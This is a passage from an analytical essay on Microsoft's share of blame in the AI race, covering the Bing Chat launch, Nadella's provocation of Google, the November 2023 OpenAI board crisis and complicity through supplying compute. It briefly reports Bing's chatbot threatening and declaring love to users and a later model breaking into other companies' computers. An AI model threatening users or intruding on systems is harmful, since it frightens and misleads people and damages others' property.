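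It is uncertain how much the cuts mattered. The final closure came after Bing Chat was public, so it cannot have caused a premature launch. The October cut came early enough to matter, and it left fewer people on the team studying the risks of using OpenAI's models. But Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, and Bove (2023) reports in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that the company said it still had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics. Microsoft said it preferred to place such staff inside product teams. That can be sensible, although someone who reports to the head of a product may find it harder to ask for a delay.

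### Microsoft's defence

Nadella told Wired that Microsoft had held back the GPT-4 version of Sydney at first because building a "safety harness" for it took a lot of work. Microsoft says this work included red teaming with OpenAI, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Specialists then red-teamed Bing itself, while other testers used it as ordinary customers would. It says it also added filters to catch harmful replies and gave the model standing instructions on how to behave. Microsoft lists the limit on conversation length among its precautions too, but doesn't explain that the limit came after the launch.

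This was serious work, and it shows that Microsoft did give thought to safety. Microsoft also argues that it could not have found the remaining faults by itself. Scott told Roose that they "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Nadella made a similar argument, saying of an AI model that "you have to align it in the world".

Roose's conversation with Bing Chat took only two hours and needed no special tools. A tester could have held the same conversation before launch, and after Tay it should have been an obvious thing to try, even though no team of testers can imagine everything that millions of people will type.

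The complaints from India are even more damaging if Scott was right that only the public could find such faults. Microsoft had already been running the kind of test that he and Nadella recommended, and one of its users reported the fault on Microsoft's own website eleven weeks before the launch. Apparently nobody with the power to act on the report read it or understood it. Microsoft therefore can't excuse the launch by saying that such faults only appear in public use.

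The complaints do not prove that Microsoft's leaders knew. Gary Marcus, an AI expert who has written critically about chatbots, asked whether the company had known in November how badly Sydney could behave and had "powered through". The evidence for this is thin, since a couple of forum posts are easy to miss in a company of Microsoft's size, and Parakhin would have been foolish to claim that there were no complaints if he had known that anyone could look one up. Semafor's reporter was willing to forgive executives for missing the posts, but not for forgetting that chatbots tend to go wrong when users provoke them. That seems right. Microsoft probably did not know about Gupta's complaint, but it ought to have known, and OpenAI's warning, if it was given before the launch as reported, makes Microsoft even harder to excuse.

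The limited release is the stronger part of Microsoft's defence, because it reduced the number of people exposed and let the company respond quickly. But a cautious company would have started with short conversations and lengthened them as it learned more, whereas Microsoft limited their length only after the trouble began. Starting with the limit would probably have spared Roose, and Microsoft could have done so without delaying the launch. It might not have spared Gupta, whose exchange went wrong after a remark about a robot, perhaps not because of its length.

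Microsoft also told Ars Technica that it wanted to answer the half of web searches that usually go unanswered. This is a good reason to build a chatbot, but it does not explain why Microsoft had to release it that February.

Microsoft may have launched Bing Chat too soon because it was racing or because it was careless. Montgomery's recording and the reports about ChatGPT suggest that it was racing, while Parakhin's surprise suggests that some of the people in charge thought the product was ready. Both explanations can be true, because people under heavy pressure to ship a product have less time to look for reasons not to, and they may sincerely believe it is safe partly because they haven't looked. The launch was too soon on either explanation, though limiting the length of conversations and assigning someone to read the complaints might have been enough to fix the problem.

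### Small harm and a bad precedent

Bing Chat seems to have done little damage. It upset some users, gave others false information and embarrassed Microsoft. It could threaten people, but it had no means of carrying out a threat, and anyone who disliked it could stop using it. If we judged the launch only by its results, we would have little reason to mention it in an argument about dangerous AI.

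The argument for taking the Indian test more seriously is that it set a bad precedent. A hospital should object when a surgeon skips the instrument count at the end of an operation, even if nothing was left inside the patient, because the next patient may be less lucky. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, applied the same principle to AI at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer testified that, if this was true, a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. By the same reasoning, the Indian test was unacceptable whether or not GPT-4 harmed anyone there.

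It is harder to show that anyone followed the precedent. Even if the allegation Musk's lawyers made about OpenAI is correct, nothing shows that the episode in India led to the conduct they alleged. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the same jury that the company's focus shifted from research towards products while she was there. Her testimony is consistent with a gradual loosening of standards, but a lab can make that shift without being influenced by Bing.

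However, Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* reports that Microsoft withdrew a model called WizardLM-2 in April 2024 because its own researchers had published it without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. So Microsoft still enforced the approval rule to some extent two years after the Indian test, at least against a research team with no important product to launch.

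Nadella's argument for letting the public find a model's faults may be the more worrying precedent. This approach is tolerable when the worst fault is an unwanted declaration of love, since the company can apologise and add a limit the following week. It is much less tolerable when a model can break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, because the public will already have been harmed by the time it finds the fault. Microsoft's approach in 2023 was safe mainly because its chatbot could do so little, and that safeguard does not last as models improve.

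## Is provoking a rival into a race worse than joining one?

When Microsoft launched Bing Chat, Satya Nadella said publicly that he wanted Google to respond. If racing is wrong, this may make Microsoft worse than a company that joins a race, because it would be to blame for its own haste and partly for Google's. But Google had begun to hurry before Nadella said anything, so his remarks can't have caused all of its haste.

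### What Nadella said

Nadella told reporters at the launch on 7 February 2023, "The race starts today," according to Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*. In an interview after the presentation, published by The Verge the next day, he called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" of search and hoped it would "come out and show that they can dance". He added, "And I want people to know that we made them dance." Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, also quotes him telling CBS that it was "a new race" in search.

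The remark about dancing is more damaging than the announcement of a race, which Nadella could have made without caring who else entered. In the dancing remark, he said he wanted Google to react and wanted the credit for it.

### What Google had already done

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a panel of Google executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council met to discuss the company's AI plans, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) reported on 21 December that Google's leadership had declared a "code red". That month Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, returned for several meetings and approved plans to put more chatbot features into search. By late January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products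 that year.

Google also loosened its safety checks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* reported in January 2023 that the company had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, according to Fast Company Middle East. Altman tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase" and called the change disappointing, although his company's chatbot had prompted it. Google's slides listed accuracy and safety as priorities for the search chatbot, but for other products the company planned only to curb, not prevent, hateful or misleading content.

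Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Semafor's report on the Bing launch already described Bard as Google's answer to Microsoft. Bard then made a factual error in a promotional video, and the mistake cut Google's market value by more than $100 billion. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

The code red came about seven weeks before Nadella's remarks, and the Bard announcement came a day before. His remarks could have affected only what Google did afterwards, and Google had already promised to release Bard "in the coming weeks". Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, credits Microsoft with starting the race, but given these dates, OpenAI has a better claim to have started it.

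Microsoft may still have put some pressure on Google before February. In January, the press reported that Microsoft was working on a version of Bing with ChatGPT's features, so Google knew a challenge was coming and may have hurried to announce Bard first. Microsoft had also paid for much of OpenAI's work, but no source found so far shows that it urged OpenAI to release ChatGPT.

### Microsoft's fear of Google

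Four years earlier, Microsoft had been the one worried about falling behind. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019 that he had once been dismissive of the leading AI labs, but was now "very, very worried" about the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. The email exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), later became a court exhibit.

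Scott's main example was BERT, Google's language model. Even with Google's design, Microsoft took about six months to train its own copy of the large version because its computers were inadequate. By then, Google had had the model for at least six months and was using similar models to improve its search results. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024) describes the exchange as the start of Microsoft's investment in AI.

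Google provoked Microsoft first only in the sense that it built a better model and used it, and by that standard every good product is a provocation. Nothing in the email suggests that Google dared Microsoft to follow. The email does make it likely that Nadella boasted in 2023 out of relief at being ahead for once, which makes the boasting easier to understand, though it was just as dangerous.

### How caution gave way

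Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reproduces an April 2023 New York Times investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees of the two companies. The investigation found that ChatGPT's success had made both companies more willing to take risks with their own ethical guidelines.

After ChatGPT came out, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told research and safety executives that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release the company's AI. In March, two reviewers recommended blocking Bard. People familiar with the process said the reviewers' director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said she had added risks to the document, and that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether Bard went ahead because it was an experiment.

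Around May 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Nadella nevertheless decided that summer that it was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. He did so months before ChatGPT was released, so Microsoft cannot say that ChatGPT's success forced it into the race.

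The best-known evidence in the investigation is an email from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about "things that can be fixed later", because the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run and the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks". He sent the email in March 2023, so it can't explain the February launch, and one executive's email is not company policy. He was also talking only about faults that Microsoft could fix later, and it is reasonable to put off some of those, but someone has to examine a fault first to find out whether it can wait.

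The academic study *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong used public documents and press reports to compare what ethics structures each company had, whether those structures could influence or delay a launch, and how much competitive pressure the company faced. Frimpong found that all four kept their principles and review teams, but that the teams had less say in decisions when the pressure to launch was high. The conflict between ethics and launch pressure was less visible at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI.

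The study can't show that competition caused the change, and Frimpong doesn't claim it can. He worked alone, without interviews or internal records, and chose companies because they had both strong competition and known disputes over ethics. A company under the same pressure whose reviewers kept their power would have been a useful comparison. Some of his evidence also predates the race. Google forced out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its research on AI ethics, well before ChatGPT existed.

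### What makes provoking worse

Suppose three ferry captains are waiting in harbour for the fog to lift. While they all wait, nobody loses anything, because the passengers have no other boat. Then Rita sails. Waiting now costs the other two their fares, so Sam sails after her. As he leaves, he radios the third captain, Tom, to say he'll enjoy watching Tom try to keep up, and Tom sails too.

All three endanger their own passengers. Rita has also made it harder for the others to do the right thing, and she would have done so even if she had never thought about them. This is the main reason starting a race is usually worse than joining one. Sam also makes it harder to wait, but less so, because Rita had already made it hard.

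Sam's message adds a different fault. He is trying to get Tom to sail, so Tom's passengers have a complaint against Sam that they wouldn't have if he had left in silence. How serious the fault is depends on whether Sam wanted Tom to sail blind, or wanted a contest and didn't think about the fog. English law makes a similar distinction. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, which replaced the old offence of incitement, it is a crime to encourage an offence with the intention that someone should commit it. Being able to foresee the offence isn't enough to prove that intention, but encouraging an offence in the belief that it will happen can be a separate crime. This is only an analogy, because launching a chatbot early is not a crime.

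When Microsoft challenged Google in February 2023, Google was already preparing to compete with OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, plainly intended Google to respond, but nothing he said suggests that he wanted it to skip its safety checks. He could have foreseen that it might, because newspapers had reported in January that Google had created a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of AI products. Encouraging a rival to go faster after reading that it is cutting its reviews is reckless, even if one only wants a good contest.

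Google could still have waited despite the pressure from Microsoft. According to Bove, Google had about 93% of the search market and Bing slightly over 3%. With that lead, Google could have kept Bard in testing for another six months and survived. Microsoft made waiting look risky, and the fall in Google's share price after Bard's error probably made it look riskier.

### Does Google's free choice let Microsoft off?

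*Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, argues that when one person's act leads to harm only through another person's free, deliberate and informed choice, we normally treat the second person as the cause of the harm. Google's choice was certainly deliberate, since it convened a review council and prepared slides. Criminal law has sometimes treated provocation as a partial excuse for people who lose their self-control, but Google acted with too much deliberation for that excuse to apply. It should bear full responsibility for releasing Bard when it did.

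Microsoft may still bear some responsibility. Hart and Honoré themselves treated persuading someone to do wrong as a separate ground of responsibility, and American law on road racing shows why it should be. In *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), a driver in a race swerved into the path of a truck while trying to overtake, and died. Pennsylvania's highest court overturned the other driver's manslaughter conviction because the dead man had chosen to take that risk. But the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, gives an example in which a driver speeds up to stop another from passing, and the two race side by side until the overtaking car hits a third. Both drivers are liable to the person in the third car.

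The difference is that the man who died in *Root* had agreed to race and the person in the third car had not. People who complain about the AI race do so on behalf of those who, like the person in the third car, never agreed to it, so Google's consent to race can't excuse Microsoft.

It is also unclear how cautious Google was before the race. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that Google executives testified in October 2023 that the company had tried to be slow and careful with AI. Google had judged an earlier chatbot, Meena, too risky to release in 2020. But Gebru thought Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, according to the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. If she is right, Google would have abandoned its caution once any rival threatened its profits. That makes Google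 look worse but does very little to excuse Microsoft, since a rival whose caution depends on its profits is easy to provoke.

### "It was only competition"

Microsoft can reply that competition policy is meant to encourage companies to challenge monopolists. The US government was suing Google over its dominance of search at the time, and in August 2024 the judge ruled that Google had broken the law to keep it. This is a good defence of building and promoting a better search engine, but not of competing by doing less testing. Airlines can safely compete on fares because they all have to follow the same maintenance rules. AI companies had few such rules in 2023, so competing to launch sooner could easily lead them to take less care.

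Microsoft can also say, almost certainly correctly, that Nadella meant competition in search, not in dangerous capabilities. He talked about search in all three interviews and speeches, and Washington Examiner's *Microsoft CEO testifies artificial intelligence will help Google hold search monopoly* (2023) reports that he later said in court that Microsoft added AI to Bing to compete in search. It would be misleading to quote him as though he had called for a race to build the most powerful AI. But he knew that the technology reached well beyond search. Fortune reports that Altman had told him OpenAI's mission was to build systems that could do "a lot of tasks at superhuman level". Google's response also went beyond search, with plans for tools to write code and make images. So even if Nadella didn't intend a wider race, Microsoft still has to explain why he shouldn't have seen one coming.

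Nadella later took back some of his claims. Testifying in the Google case on 2 October 2023, he attributed them to the "exuberance of someone who has like 3 percent share" and hoped for 3.5 percent, according to Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Testifies in U.S. v. Google*. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) notes that he had a reason to play Bing down, because boasting about it would have helped Google's defence. His modesty is still believable, because Bing had gained almost no market share. But he regretted overestimating Bing, not encouraging Google to hurry.

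Bing's failure suggests that Microsoft's challenge affected Google less than Nadella had hoped, and so that his boast did little harm. The boast adds to Microsoft's blame because it was reckless, but much less than it would have if Google had not already been racing. The race continued. In May 2025 Jay Parikh, who leads Microsoft's core AI engineering, told Axios that his job was "all about speed" (*Microsoft's need for AI speed*, 2025). Goldman (2025) reports that in December Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI because of Google's Gemini 3 and promised a new model within a week.

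## Did Microsoft undo a safety check in November 2023?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was reinstated within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Microsoft had no vote in either decision, but it offered to employ Altman and any staff who followed him, and its executives told him what they thought of candidates for the new board. If the old board was a safeguard against reckless haste, Microsoft helped to remove it, whether or not it meant to.

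### What the board's power was for

Investors in a start-up usually get board seats, which let them help choose its managers. OpenAI deliberately kept its investors off its board. The nonprofit owned the company that managed the business, so the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the directors had to put safe AI that benefits humanity ahead of investors' profits. Most of the directors had to be independent, with no shares in OpenAI.

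Directors who gain nothing from a launch are better placed to doubt that a model is ready than managers who need to raise money. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman often pointed out that the board could fire him.

Microsoft had accepted these terms. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that the 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right. Microsoft's veto over some of OpenAI's major decisions gave it no say in who ran the company.

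### The five days

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo.

On Thursday evening, the board told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday, it told Altman he was fired and published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft learned of the firing from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to court exhibits that GeekWire reviewed. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from OpenAI within hours. Microsoft's chief executive said that day that the company remained committed to OpenAI and "to Mira and the team" (*A statement from Microsoft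 Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023).

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he sent him a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk" about 32 hours after his dismissal.

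Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI. The money would have matched their pay and replaced the shares they would lose by leaving. Nadella confirmed this estimate in a deposition, but *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at trial he acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion.

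Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight Nadella posted that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team, and that he looked forward to working with Shear.

On Monday nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought both men back. "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", they wrote. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, confirmed the offer publicly on Tuesday morning. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board.

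### The texts about the new board

While negotiating his return on Tuesday, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Many of the names missing from the first public version of their messages came out when Nadella testified in May 2026. GeekWire reports that Scott responded with a "strong, strong no" to the idea of Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive, but dropped the idea after Nadella mentioned Gordon's links to Amazon, where he had sat on the board for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

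Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, a former head of Xerox. Smith suggested Anne Sweeney, a former president of a television group, and Leslie Kilgore, who had run marketing at Netflix. Scott offered a longer list, mostly of technology executives but also including a co-chair of Human Rights Watch. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, he said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

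Altman eventually proposed three directors: D'Angelo, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Smith thought Summers "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked whether Microsoft could "live with it". Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

GeekWire compares Microsoft's role to a "shadow veto". That may fairly describe what happened to Greene and Gordon, but Microsoft gave way on Summers. None of the candidates GeekWire identifies as Microsoft's suggestions joined the first new board, and D'Angelo stayed although he had voted to dismiss Altman. The old directors also had enough bargaining power to keep Altman off the board at first and to get an investigation into the events behind his dismissal.

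Microsoft did gain influence afterwards. In December 2023 it got the right to have a non-voting observer on the board. Desmond-Hellmann became a director in March 2024, when Altman also regained his seat.

### What the other investors did

Microsoft was not the only investor that wanted Altman back. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm and OpenAI's second-largest shareholder, was helping Microsoft organise the effort, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*. Thrive and another venture firm, Sequoia Capital, had been in touch with Microsoft and Altman over the weekend, according to a Financial Times report carried by Today in the Markets. Investors and employees were considering removing the board, among other options. One person involved said the effort had been under way "since the minute" of the dismissal, which was too soon for anyone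 to have weighed the board's reasons.

*OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023), citing Bloomberg, reports that Tiger Global, an investment firm, also took part. The investors were already looking at possible replacement directors that weekend, including Taylor, whom the employees also named in their letter.

Tong, Hu and Godoy reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*, that some investors were taking legal advice about suing the directors. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, lists Khosla Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive, Tiger Global and Sequoia among the firms whose investments were in danger, but does not say which of them were considering a lawsuit or what they would have claimed. No source found so far shows that any of them sued.

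Microsoft's plan was riskier for the venture firms than for Microsoft. If Altman and the staff moved there, Microsoft would have the people it wanted, while the other investors would own shares in a company with almost no staff. *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) explains that the firms might have funded a new company led by Altman and Brockman, but couldn't if the pair stayed at Microsoft. The job offer therefore gave the firms another reason to press the board to give in.

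Investors could also put pressure on the staff. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Kahn (2023) reports in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that investors were threatening to withdraw from the deal, which gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back. We therefore can't treat the letter simply as 670 independent judgements that the board was wrong.

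If there is any blame, the venture firms share some of it, because they seem to have wanted the board gone as much as Microsoft did. But their investments gave them no control over OpenAI, and they owned no data centres that the staff could move to. A threat to sue might have frightened the directors, but it would not have given the employees another place to work.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

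The board complained about Altman's honesty in its public statement and did not mention safety. If the board dismissed him over a personal quarrel, Microsoft may have interfered in OpenAI's affairs without undoing a safety check.

The best evidence of the board's reasons is a report that Sutskever wrote for the other directors before the vote. According to Piedmont Exedra, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe artificial general intelligence. The report is better evidence than the directors' later statements because he wrote it before anyone had to defend the dismissal in public. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

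McCauley's testimony is mostly about whether the board could believe Altman. She described resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events", and said the board had heard that others at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty. This worried her because the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". One alleged lie concerned Toner, who had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman misled another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner removed.

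Toner testified that launching ChatGPT without telling the board showed that OpenAI's processes for decisions affecting its mission "were inadequate". The board also objected to the unapproved test in India.

Murati's complaints were less about safety. She was concerned that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She also said he had undermined her and created chaos. People could make much the same complaints about bad managers in other industries. She signed the employees' letter and supported his return.

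This testimony suggests that the board dismissed Altman mainly because it no longer believed what he told it, not to stop a particular dangerous model. But a board that meets a few times a year depends on its chief executive to tell it which models are coming and how staff have tested them. If it can't trust those reports, it can dismiss him on safety grounds without proving that any model is dangerous. The directors' complaint about honesty was therefore partly about safety, though they explained that poorly.

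Even without Altman, OpenAI might not have slowed down. The board's first choice to replace him was Murati, who had helped oversee the partnership with Microsoft and could well have kept the same launch dates. But in November 2023 OpenAI did lose a board that had shown it was willing to dismiss a chief executive it did not trust.

### Would the staff have left without Microsoft's offer?

Nadella's main defence is that OpenAI was already falling apart and Microsoft only tried to hire the people who were leaving. Brockman, the head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Altman was discussing starting a new company. McCauley had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an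 evil coup".

Nadella told the jury that he wanted to stop these people from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's AI company, xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, although the press had reported that Microsoft was helping to lead the effort. Both may be true, since Microsoft could have pressed hard for his return without demanding it.

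But leaving for a company that did not yet exist would have been risky. The new company would have needed money and scarce chips, and the employees would have given up shares they were about to sell. Microsoft could replace the shares, already ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, and held a licence to most of OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have gone on with much the same work there.

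Suppose a school's governors dismiss the headmaster, and most of the teachers say they will resign. The governors may reasonably expect many of them to stay. Then the richest parent announces he will open a school next door under the same headmaster and match every teacher's salary and pension. The governors can no longer dismiss the headmaster and keep the school, even though the parent has not forced anyone to do anything and may care only about his children's lessons.

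Toner similarly testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Toner has a motive to say this, because it makes the board look less responsible for its defeat. But Sutskever also said he had changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. He called his vote to bring Altman back "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

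Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed the letter because she feared the company's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. She thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. In her case, Microsoft's offer led her to support Altman even though she did not want to work there. We don't know how many others signed for the same reason.

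Some employees would certainly have left without Microsoft's offer, perhaps enough to make the board give in. But the offer made the board's position much worse, because the directors might have waited out the earlier threat, whereas now the company could empty within days. Microsoft probably helped defeat the board, but nobody can show that the board would otherwise have won.

### Does the board's silence excuse Microsoft?

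Nadella said he asked the directors for a specific explanation and never got one. He suspected jealousy or poor communication and described their handling of the dismissal as "amateur city". The criticism is serious because the board was asking hundreds of people to accept the loss of a popular chief executive on trust, even though it had a report from its own chief scientist that might have persuaded some of them. It also gave Murati less than a day to prepare. With a good case and a better plan, the board might have kept more of the staff.

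But the directors did not need Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft had accepted a structure meant to let them act against an investor's wishes. Their silence also weakens Nadella's claim that safety was not the problem. He said he didn't know why they had dismissed Altman, so he couldn't rule safety out. By 19 November the press was reporting that Sutskever and Altman had disagreed about how fast to sell potentially dangerous technology and how to protect the public.

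Nadella also testified that Altman had started the discussion about new directors and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Altman did ask, and Taylor testified that the outgoing board formally appointed the new one. But by Tuesday nearly all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to move to Microsoft, which gave Microsoft's opinions more weight than an ordinary adviser's. The directors could reject a particular candidate, as long as they reached an agreement that brought Altman back.

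### What Microsoft meant to do

We can tell whether Microsoft intended to harm oversight or merely foresaw the harm by asking whether its plans would have failed without it. A dentist drilling a tooth foresees pain but does not intend it, because the treatment would work just as well without it, whereas a torturer using the same drill needs the pain to succeed.

By this test, Microsoft may not have intended the job offer to weaken the board. If Altman and his staff had gone back to work the next day under the old directors, Microsoft would have kept the people it wanted and saved $25 billion. Nadella testified that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", and he publicly welcomed Shear. No source found so far shows that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's money or computers, which would have been a more direct way to pressure the board.

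The messages are also consistent with another reading. If Nadella preferred to see Altman back at OpenAI, the offer was useful partly because it pressured the directors to take him back. Smith promised to support Altman "in whatever way is needed" while Altman was negotiating against them. An executive in the middle of a crisis may not have separated the two aims.

The harm was easy to foresee in either case, because offering jobs to nearly all of an organisation's employees may force its board to give in.

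Microsoft more clearly intended to change the board. On the Monday, Nadella told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Microsoft may not have wanted a weaker board, since an investor can reasonably ask for experienced directors who will warn it before they do something drastic. But a board that has to warn its largest investor before dismissing a chief executive gives that investor time to organise against the decision, and the founders had designed the board to resist this kind of pressure.

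Microsoft's objections to Greene and Gordon are the hardest part of its conduct to defend. Companies often avoid directors with ties to a competitor because they may have a conflict of interest, but here the competitors were Microsoft's, and the OpenAI board's duty was to humanity. A director who preferred Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's might have been bad for Microsoft without being bad for OpenAI's mission. Nadella was deliberately using his influence over a charity's board to protect Microsoft's business.

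The messages contain no evidence that anyone at Microsoft wanted AI to be less safe. Nadella and his colleagues seem to have treated the board as a business problem and given little thought to what it was supposed to prevent. That is less blameworthy than deliberately destroying a safety check, but Microsoft had invested in OpenAI for four years under a structure that existed to protect the public from investors like itself. Before helping to replace the board, it should have asked what would take the place of the old board's safety oversight.

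### Could a better board have held out?

Fan and Nguyen think OpenAI's structure was flawed from the start. They argue that it left safety decisions to a few people with little experience of running nonprofits, and that the company's dependence on Microsoft's money conflicted with its mission. They propose a law requiring companies like OpenAI to have a committee of directors responsible for AI safety.

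Such a committee might have helped in 2023 by keeping a record of particular failures, such as the test in India. The board could have used that record to explain its decision. The committee would also have made it harder to choose new directors without anyone mentioning safety. Campbell was concerned that the members who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those who left. OpenAI has since set up a safety committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who joined the board in 2024.

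But the committee's members would have faced the same letter from the same employees. Kahn argued during the crisis that OpenAI had in effect given Microsoft control, whatever the terms of their contracts, by turning to one company for most of its money and computing power. The Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in December 2023 because of Microsoft's "potentially important role" in Altman's return. It decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. The Authority relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computers, so its decision is weaker evidence of how much power Microsoft had in November 2023.

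Adding suppliers does not protect OpenAI's board against another job offer like Microsoft's, because any company with enough money and chips could make one, including the new suppliers.

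## Does supplying computing power make a company complicit?

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was an emergency measure. The partners usually provide the labs with money and compute. A company is complicit if it is responsible for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Whether supplying compute makes the partners complicit depends partly on what complicity requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

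### Three accounts of complicity

In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) bases responsibility on participation. When two friends have a picnic and one buys the wine and the other the cheese, each intends to do his part in something they do together, which Kutz calls a participatory intention. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes his central principle, which begins, "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate" in their wrong. Kutz holds that this is true "independently of the actual difference I make", because many people can together cause a terrible harm even when no single person made a difference to it. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, nobody would be accountable for that harm.

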